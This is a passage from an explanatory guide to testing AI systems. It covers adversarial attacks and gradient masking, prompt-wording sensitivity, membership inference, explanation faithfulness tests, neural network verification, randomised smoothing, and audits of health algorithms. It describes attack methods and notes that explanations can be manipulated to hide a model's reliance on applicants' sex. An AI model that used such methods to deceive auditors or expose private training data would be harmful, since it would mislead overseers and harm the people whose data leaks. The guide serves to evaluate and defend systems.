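
xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

- xᵢ is the altered image after i steps. The search starts from a random point within the budget.
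- y is the correct label.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label.
- ∇L(xᵢ, y) is the gradient, which tells the tester how the loss would change if each colour value went up slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down.
- α is the size of each step.
- B is the set of permitted images, and Proj_B moves any value that has left the set back to the nearest permitted one.

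In this example, two colour values are 100 and 150, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example starts from the original image and assumes that raising the first value and lowering the second always increases the loss. After one step, the values are 102 and 148. After four, they are 108 and 142. A fifth step would take them to 110 and 140, so the projection returns them to 108 and 142.

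Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and PGD breaks 300 of them. Its robust accuracy is then 60%. PGD may have missed changes within the budget that would break some of the remaining 600 images. If a better attack breaks another 150, robust accuracy falls to 45%. Further attacks can lower the figure but not raise it, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

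Even strong attacks miss some vulnerabilities. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks, GRS and sAA, that are limited to changing a few pixels. Across 13 tests on CIFAR-10, GRS succeeded on 455 images where sAA failed, and sAA succeeded on 263 where GRS failed. A tester who ran only one of them would have overestimated robustness. The term "robust accuracy" can hide this problem. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the field came to use it for accuracy under one particular PGD attack, and the result depends heavily on the attack's settings.

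A failed attack is also much weaker evidence than a random sample with no errors. A tester can calculate an upper bound on a tool's failure rate from 3,000 random cases without a mistake, but not from 3,000 failed attempts to break one image, because those attempts aren't a random sample of what a future attacker would try. Only a mathematical proof can cover every permitted change. A successful attack, however, proves that a harmful change exists for that image.

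Even a correct robust accuracy applies only to the threat model used in the test. A classifier that resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture or sticks a label on the object.

### Defences that failed stronger tests

PGD works only if the gradient gives it a useful direction to search. Multiplying a model's raw class scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. But the model's confidence rises to almost 100%, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published defence whose gradient values were nearly all zero. When they divided its scores by a constant, PGD worked much better. The defence had made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them, which researchers call gradient masking.

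*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used steps that have no gradient, while others added randomness or ran very long chains of calculation. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness, and attacked again. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other.

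One of the nine defenses, which did not mask its gradients, held up better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It used adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes. Developers alter the training images with PGD and train the model to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection when the attacker's budget is measured with another distance.

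Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masked gradients. For example, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list is not a conclusive test.

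By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using well-known techniques. The researchers who proposed a defence had often tested it with an attack designed for a different one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

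### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A buyer can't commission a research project for every model, so Croce and Hein designed a standard test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, each with a different loss, one of which is unaffected by the scaling trick;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and so is immune to masked gradients.

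They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a conclusive one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results and accepts tailored attacks as a supplement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each test and, for comparison, the best ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images.

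| Test and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard still fails on a quarter of the images when an attacker can make barely visible changes. It also misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model, partly because the ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related design, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024,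 so newer methods may do better.

A high AutoAttack score can greatly overstate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the model's answers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 11%. While searching for adversarial images, the stronger attack replaced the defence's way of combining answers with a simple average, averaged over the randomness and took more steps. The test used only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain a difference that large.

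In the first version of the report, a programming error in the stronger test let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The defence's inventor found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them against the budget with a separate program. An auditor who is told that a model is easy to break should ask for the same check.

Tailored testing takes skilled people a lot of time, though AI may reduce that time. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 research defences in their original code. AI agents have improved greatly since.

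### Wording and format in language models

A language model should give the same answer when a question is reworded. Testers check this with the metamorphic method described earlier, comparing the answers to different wordings. They also vary the prompt's layout, such as its spacing or the marks that separate worked examples.

Changing only a prompt's layout can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the separator between examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which one format beat another by as much as 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The largest reported effects are not typical. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. Even a 6.4-point gap can reverse a close comparison between two models. According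 to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing changed the models' rankings in an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One language model reworded each benchmark problem, a second discarded versions that no longer had the same answer, and a third marked the replies. On average, about 20 versions of each problem remained. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right in their original wording. It got only 38.2% right in every version, and 99.2% in at least one.

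The 38.2% is a strict measure. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly would get all 20 right for only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of problems. A user who asks once, in ordinary words, will see accuracy much closer to the average over versions than to the worst case. The worst case matters more when a mistake has serious consequences, or when users can keep rewording a question until they get the answer they want.

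Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test. In one example, Phi-4 correctly adds up the thickness of four books, but when the problem is reworded as a series of questions, it replies that there is not enough information. The part of the reworded problem printed in the paper contains no thicknesses. If the full version left them out too, Phi-4 was right. Changing the models that did the rewording, checking and marking reduced the average share of problems with a newly wrong answer from 46% to as little as 34%, although the ranking of the tested models by fragility changed little. Thakur and colleagues did not compare the checks with human judgement.

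They also report that rewording lowers strong models' scores more than it raises them. Much of this difference arises because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points.

For the hiring tool, a tester could reorder the sections of each CV, change the bullet points and paraphrase the job advertisement, then report the share of decisions that change. The result would apply only to those edits and that version of the tool. Testers also check whether a model's safeguards hold against deliberate attempts at misuse, but one failed attempt does not show that every attempt would fail.

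### Finding out who was in the training data

Models often behave differently on their training data than on other data, and this can reveal private information. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of its HIV patients. Anyone who can work out that a particular person's record was used learns that the person has HIV. A membership inference test measures this risk by trying to distinguish training records from other records.

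In the simplest version, which *Win-k* (2025) describes, the tester calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. This guess is often wrong because some text is easy for any model to predict. In a stronger attack, the tester trains many similar models, called reference models, each on a random half of a large dataset, so that about half of them are trained on any given record. The losses of the two groups of models on that record show what loss to expect from the target model if it was trained on the record and if it wasn't.

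Researchers had seldom tried this on language models because each reference model has to be trained. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. When models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Repetition made the attack more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.62 for a small model that saw all the data once to 0.74 for one that saw half of the data twice.

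Because AUC averages over all thresholds, it can hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies 20 patients with near certainty and guesses about the other 980 has an AUC close to 0.5, but those 20 people have lost their privacy. Testers therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack on models that developers had trained further on a smaller dataset. The attack identified 19.8% of the training records in one dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of records not used in training, and 2.6% in another while wrongly flagging 0.1%.

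How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on the base rate, as precision did in the hiring example. A flag at the first setting would be right about 95% of the time if half of the candidate records were in the training data, but only about 17% of the time if one in 100 were.

Some published success rates for membership inference attacks come from a badly designed comparison. The tester treats documents from before the model's training cut-off as members and later ones as non-members, so an attack can score well by recognising newer topics without detecting whether a document was used in training. Hayes and colleagues cite AUC values of around 0.8 from such tests, and note that similar attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled comparisons. A sound test assigns records to the member and non-member sets at random.

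A low score does not show that a model is private, because a better attack may succeed and the model may leak information other than membership. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily an attacker could get the model to reproduce it. A vendor that fine-tunes the hiring tool with several passes over past applications also can't rely on results for large models trained on their data only once.

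### Checking explanations by deletion

A rejected applicant may want to know why, and many tools can list the parts of an application that supposedly mattered most. The explanation is faithful if those parts did drive the score. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible, as Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning did in the hiring experiments.

A deletion test checks a ranking of the inputs as follows:

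1. Record the tool's score for the complete application.
2. Remove the part that the explanation ranks highest and record the new score.
3. Remove the next part, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Repeat with the parts in random order and compare the two curves.

Suppose an application has four parts and a score of 0.9. If the tester removes the parts one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, the score drops to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the tester removes them in random order, it drops on average to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, is 0.30 for the explanation's order and 0.50 for random order. A lower area is better, because removing the parts that matter should reduce the score quickly.

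*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran such a test on 30 series of sales figures, measuring how much each deletion changed the forecast. In all five repetitions, deleting inputs in the explanation's order changed the forecast clearly faster than deleting them in random order. Random order is a weak baseline, however. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of weather and climate models, also compares its ranking with one that puts the largest input values first, and finds some overlap between the two.

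Testers can also keep only the top-ranked parts and check whether the score holds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this sufficiency, and calls the drop after deletion comprehensiveness. The two measures can give conflicting results. If a CV mentions a qualification twice and the tool needs only one mention, keeping one preserves the score, but deleting that one doesn't lower it.

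The main objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike those the model normally receives, such as a CV with the whole employment history blanked out. If the score drops, the tool may have relied on the history, or it may react badly to a large gap. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to distinguish these two causes. ROAR retrains the model on data with the same parts removed, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar, but the tester then has a different model from the one that made the decision. ROAD fills the gap with plausible content, because the shape of a gap can reveal the answer.

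Tests that use unnatural inputs can also be cheated. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on a feature that it used for real ones. A vendor could do the same to hide a hiring tool's reliance on applicants' sex. An auditor would be more likely to notice this by replacing parts of a CV with realistic alternatives, such as a different job or university, but someone would have to decide which alternatives are realistic.

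## Mathematical proofs of robustness and fairness

When an attack on a model fails, a better attack might still succeed. Formal verification can sometimes rule this out by proving a claim of this form:

for every input x in a set S, the model's output for x is correct

For an image classifier, S might contain every version of a photograph in which no colour value changes by more than 8. The international standard on such proofs, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), divides the work into three steps. The developer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement just as precisely, and applies a method that checks whether the function meets the requirement. The method can produce a proof, a counterexample (an input in S that breaks the requirement) or neither.

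### Bounds for a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It uses ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = 0.3 − h1 − h2

The claim that the output is always positive is true. One hidden value is always 0 and the other is the difference between the inputs, which is at most 0.2, so the output can't fall below 0.1. This shortcut is easy to see here, but a verifier needs a method that also works on networks with thousands of hidden units.

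The simplest one, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x2 − x1.
2. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output lies between 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.3.

The lower bound is negative, so the method proves nothing, even though no counterexample exists. The method allows h1 and h2 to be 0.2 at the same time, which would require x1 to be both larger and smaller than x2. Interval bounds are quick to calculate and always contain the true range, but they are often too wide because they ignore how the values depend on each other.

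Linear relaxation keeps some of this information. Write z for x1 − x2. Between z = −0.2 and z = 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives:

h1 ≤ 0.5z + 0.1

h2 ≤ −0.5z + 0.1

Adding the two lines cancels z and gives h1 + h2 of at most 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.1, which proves the claim.

Zonotopes do something similar by writing each quantity as a central value plus error terms that several quantities can share. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.1ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1ε2, where ε1 and ε2 can take any value from −1 to 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents zonotopes as an efficient improvement on intervals, but notes that verifiers must limit the number of error terms to stay fast.

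The straight lines are only approximations. At z = 0 they allow h1 and h2 to be 0.1 each, although both are really 0. This does not affect the result in the example, because the output is lowest at the ends of the range. In a deeper network, the bounds on later layers would have to allow for these impossible values and would usually get wider from layer to layer.

### Splitting the problem into cases

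If the number going into a ReLU can't change sign, the ReLU either passes it on unchanged or returns 0, so no approximation is needed. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the standard term "stable" for such a unit. A verifier can make an unstable unit stable by treating the two signs as separate cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.2, so the output is at least 0.1.
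- If x1 < x2, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.2, so the output is again at least 0.1.

Every permitted input belongs to one of the cases, so even simple intervals now prove the claim. Branch and bound automates this:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole set of inputs.
2. If the lower bound is positive, stop, because the claim is proved.
3. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, for instance with PGD, and stop if one turns up.
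4. If none does, split the set in two, often by the sign of an unstable unit, and repeat the procedure for each part.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that adds conditions such as x1 ≥ x2 to its zonotopes, which tightens the bounds in each part. Tight bounds matter because the number of parts can double with every split. A network with 300 unstable units could need 2³⁰⁰ parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

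No known method avoids this growth for every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found any. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "a or b or not c".

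A network can represent a 3-SAT problem, with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the condition above fails and 0 when it holds. If the output starts at 1 and subtracts a penalty like this for each condition, it can stay at 1 only if every condition holds. Subtracting ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which takes two more hidden units, excludes fractions because for x between 0 and 1 this expression is 0 only at 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

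NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the verifiers answered all 100 correctly.

### The 2026 verification contest

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run each verifier on the same problems with the same time limits, typically a few minutes or less per case. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, settled 3,164 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

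These are the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems:

| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
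| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning verifier proved all 18 claims about the largest network in the contest, but some of those claims allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the cases unsettled for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. No verifier proved any case for the traffic sign networks, although two of the three were over 95% accurate on German signs.

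The people who proposed the problems chose their difficulty, so the 94% is not an estimate for networks in general. For the vision transformers, they removed every image on which an attack succeeded or a simple method gave a proof.

Verifiers also contain errors. In one verification contest, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of them, but the people who proposed the cases had already removed the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose a faulty verifier. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers in other parts of the contest. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

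Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds at every step. When an output is very close to the cut-off, two computers may give different results on whether an input is a counterexample. The organisers fixed the software version used for checking, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't establish which computer is right.

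### The cost in accuracy

Certified training can make a network easier to verify by including worst-case bounds in the quantity that training minimises. Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracy of six recent image classifiers trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

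| Test and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
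| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

A buyer who insisted on proofs at 8/255 would get a model about 36 points less accurate on unaltered images than the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard. A better attack could lower the leaderboard model's 75.3% robust accuracy, but it couldn't lower the certified 35.5% if the verifier is correct.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's speed. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network scores almost six points lower than the normal one, but the verifier timed out on more images for the wide network. If all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust.

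### Randomised smoothing

For a model too large to verify exactly, a tester can settle for a statistical guarantee. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on the model's size or design. It turns the original model into a smoothed one, whose answer is the class that the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the radius formula in 2019. The procedure is:

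1. Run the model on a small number of noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run it on a larger number of fresh copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound p for the probability of that class.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the class and the radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99), about 2.33, is the point below which 99% of a standard bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change to the image smaller than this cannot alter the smoothed model's answer. The copies in step 2 must be fresh for the same reason a test set must be.

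The formula works because moving an image a short distance only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely. If a class has probability p for the original image, its probability for an image at distance d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability is still at least 90% at a distance of 0.5. It could fall to 50% at a distance of 1.16, and beyond that another class might be more likely.

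The guarantee can be wrong because p is estimated from a sample. If a tester certifies 1,000 images at 99.9% confidence each, about one of the radii could be too large. At that confidence, a lower bound of 0.99 on p requires at least 688 noisy copies, and the model must give all of them the same answer. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be only 1.91. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the user also has to run the model many times for each new image. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides detail, so the model makes more mistakes.

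Whether 1.16 is a useful radius depends on the image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, a distance of 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover it. If the change is spread evenly, the radius allows about 5/255 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1/255 for each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input.

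### Proofs of individual fairness

An experiment with paired inputs checks the pairs that the tester runs. A verifier can try to prove the same property for all possible pairs. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, separate an application into sensitive features s, such as sex, and other features x. A classifier f is individually fair if:

f(x, s1) = f(x, s2), for every x and every two values s1 and s2

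This is narrower than the idea Dwork and colleagues proposed, because it compares only applications that are identical apart from the sensitive features. The developer sets a range for each of the other features, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, and the verifier looks within those ranges for two such applications that get different decisions.

Few ordinary classifiers pass verification. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier study of 25 classifiers for three tasks, in which the verifier found counterexamples for 19, was inconclusive for six and proved none fair. A classifier fails if there is a single counterexample anywhere in the permitted ranges, even if no real applicant resembles it.

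A local proof covers only inputs close to one person's application. *FairProof* (2024) describes a way to give each person such a proof. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula within each. For every combination of sensitive features, the method measures how far the person's other features are from the nearest region boundary where the decision changes. From these measurements it calculates a distance within which the other features can vary without changing the decision, whatever the sensitive features are. The vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the person check the result without seeing the weights.

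Zhang and Sun instead build fairness into training. They start with a network that is provably fair because its output barely depends on its input. In the simplest case, all its weights are zero and everyone gets the same output. Training then changes the weights only in ways they proved keep the network fair. It does this with randomised response, a survey technique that protects sensitive answers by adding randomness to them. They report high accuracy on standard datasets, with much less computation than certified training.

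The definition is weak, however, because any model that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies it. The tool described earlier that required five years of unbroken experience would therefore pass, even though it rejected half of the qualified women.

### Statistical guarantees for language models

Exact verification does not yet extend to complete language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that solvers and abstract interpretation, which includes interval and zonotope methods, work only on small networks. The paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

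*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how far verifiers have got. A sentence of 20 words with five possible synonyms for each has about 95 trillion versions. Instead of listing them, Ladner and Althoff represent each word as a point in space and enclose the points for its synonyms in one region. They could not carry these regions through a whole model, so they worked on one layer at a time. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they proved how far a simplified copy of a layer can depart from the original. Researchers use such copies to interpret the model. The proof does not cover the text that GPT-2 produces.

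Researchers have used sampling to test for bias. *Lumos* (2025) describes a language for specifying such tests. The tester starts with prompts that are identical except for a person's sex or race, and adds to each the same randomly generated prefix, designed to provoke a biased reply. An automated judge then decides whether the replies differ in meaning, giving one yes-or-no result per set of prompts.

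The tester can calculate a confidence interval from these results. If the judge finds bias in 10 of 100 random samples, the 95% interval for the true rate of bias is about 5% to 18%. This guarantee covers only prefixes generated the same way, so users who write different prompts may encounter more bias or less. The calculation also assumes that the judge's decisions are correct.

*COFT* (2026) changes how a model writes instead of measuring its output. At each step, the model processes both the original prompt and a copy with the sensitive attribute masked. The method blends the two sets of scores for the next token (a word or part of a word) and keeps only tokens that pass a cut-off in both versions. It sets the cut-offs by conformal prediction, which uses calibration examples to limit how often a rule fails on new ones. The method needs no retraining, and in tests on open models it reduced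 measured bias while largely preserving performance.

The guarantee in *COFT* applies to each token separately and holds on average over prompts like those used for calibration. If each token had a 99% chance of meeting the condition, independently of the others, a 200-token reply would meet it at every token only 13% of the time. *COFT* warns users not to mistake the guarantee for immunity from bias, particularly when the data change.

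### Choosing what to prove

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof may cover few of the changes that cause harm. In one set of contest problems, about robots that recognise objects indoors, the winning verifier proved 93 of 100 cases, but the proofs covered camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A moving robot would exceed those limits almost immediately.

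A set can also be too broad. In the same problems, each pixel may take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement, independently of the others. Some of the resulting images could not come from any camera position, so a counterexample may be an image that the robot would never see. The sets in the sentence classification problems are also too broad. Each is a box around the lists of 30 numbers that a language model produced from reworded versions of a sentence, and most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence. The proofs also cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes these numbers as input. If the language model converts a harmless rewording into numbers outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

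The objection is weaker when a network has a few inputs with clear physical meanings. The collision avoidance networks receive five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can state which advice would be wrong across a range of situations. A vendor of a hiring tool that reads a form could try to prove that additional relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score. Collins Aerospace contributed problems of this type to the contest, with networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. No current verifier could prove such a claim for a tool that reads whole CVs with a language model.

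ISO/IEC 24029-2 addresses part of the problem by requiring developers to define what they are proving. They must describe the domain, or set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes. A stability claim must state at least the input range, the output range and the property they expect to hold. Developers may use such claims to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task and the claims cover the same domain and objective. The standard also states that a local proof doesn't extend to other examples. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), surveys other ways of assessing robustness.

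A buyer can use these details to check whether the proved range includes the conditions in which the system will operate. But the requirements for a stability claim set no minimum size for that range. A robot vendor could meet them with a proof that covers camera movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre, as long as the vendor stated that figure.

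## Observing systems in use

Observing a system in use shows how it treats real patients or applicants, at the cut-offs their hospital or employer has set and alongside staff who may ignore its advice. Proofs and laboratory tests cover inputs that someone chose beforehand. Observation has exposed faults that the developers' own tests missed, but it depends on facts that outsiders often can't get, such as an applicant's ethnic group or what would have happened to someone the system rejected.

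### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published a study of one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. They had its scores for almost 50,000 primary care patients at a teaching hospital, along with each patient's self-reported race, medical costs and health records. This let them compare black and white patients with the same score.

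The abstract reprinted in the Living Library's *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for help, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised black patients' share of those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

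The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A tester who checked calibration against cost, the outcome the developers had chosen, would have found little wrong. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with illness. A laboratory could have done the same, but only if it had the health records and thought to question whether cost was the right target.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper on what health staff need to know about AI, points out that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer largely answered that objection for this algorithm. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined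 predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

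Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the sepsis model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a value of 0.65. Individual results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

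According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), one likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. If the score rises after the order, it looks like a successful prediction in old records, but the doctor on the ward learns nothing new from it.

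In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they used the cut-off in each that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off (scores run from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
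| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

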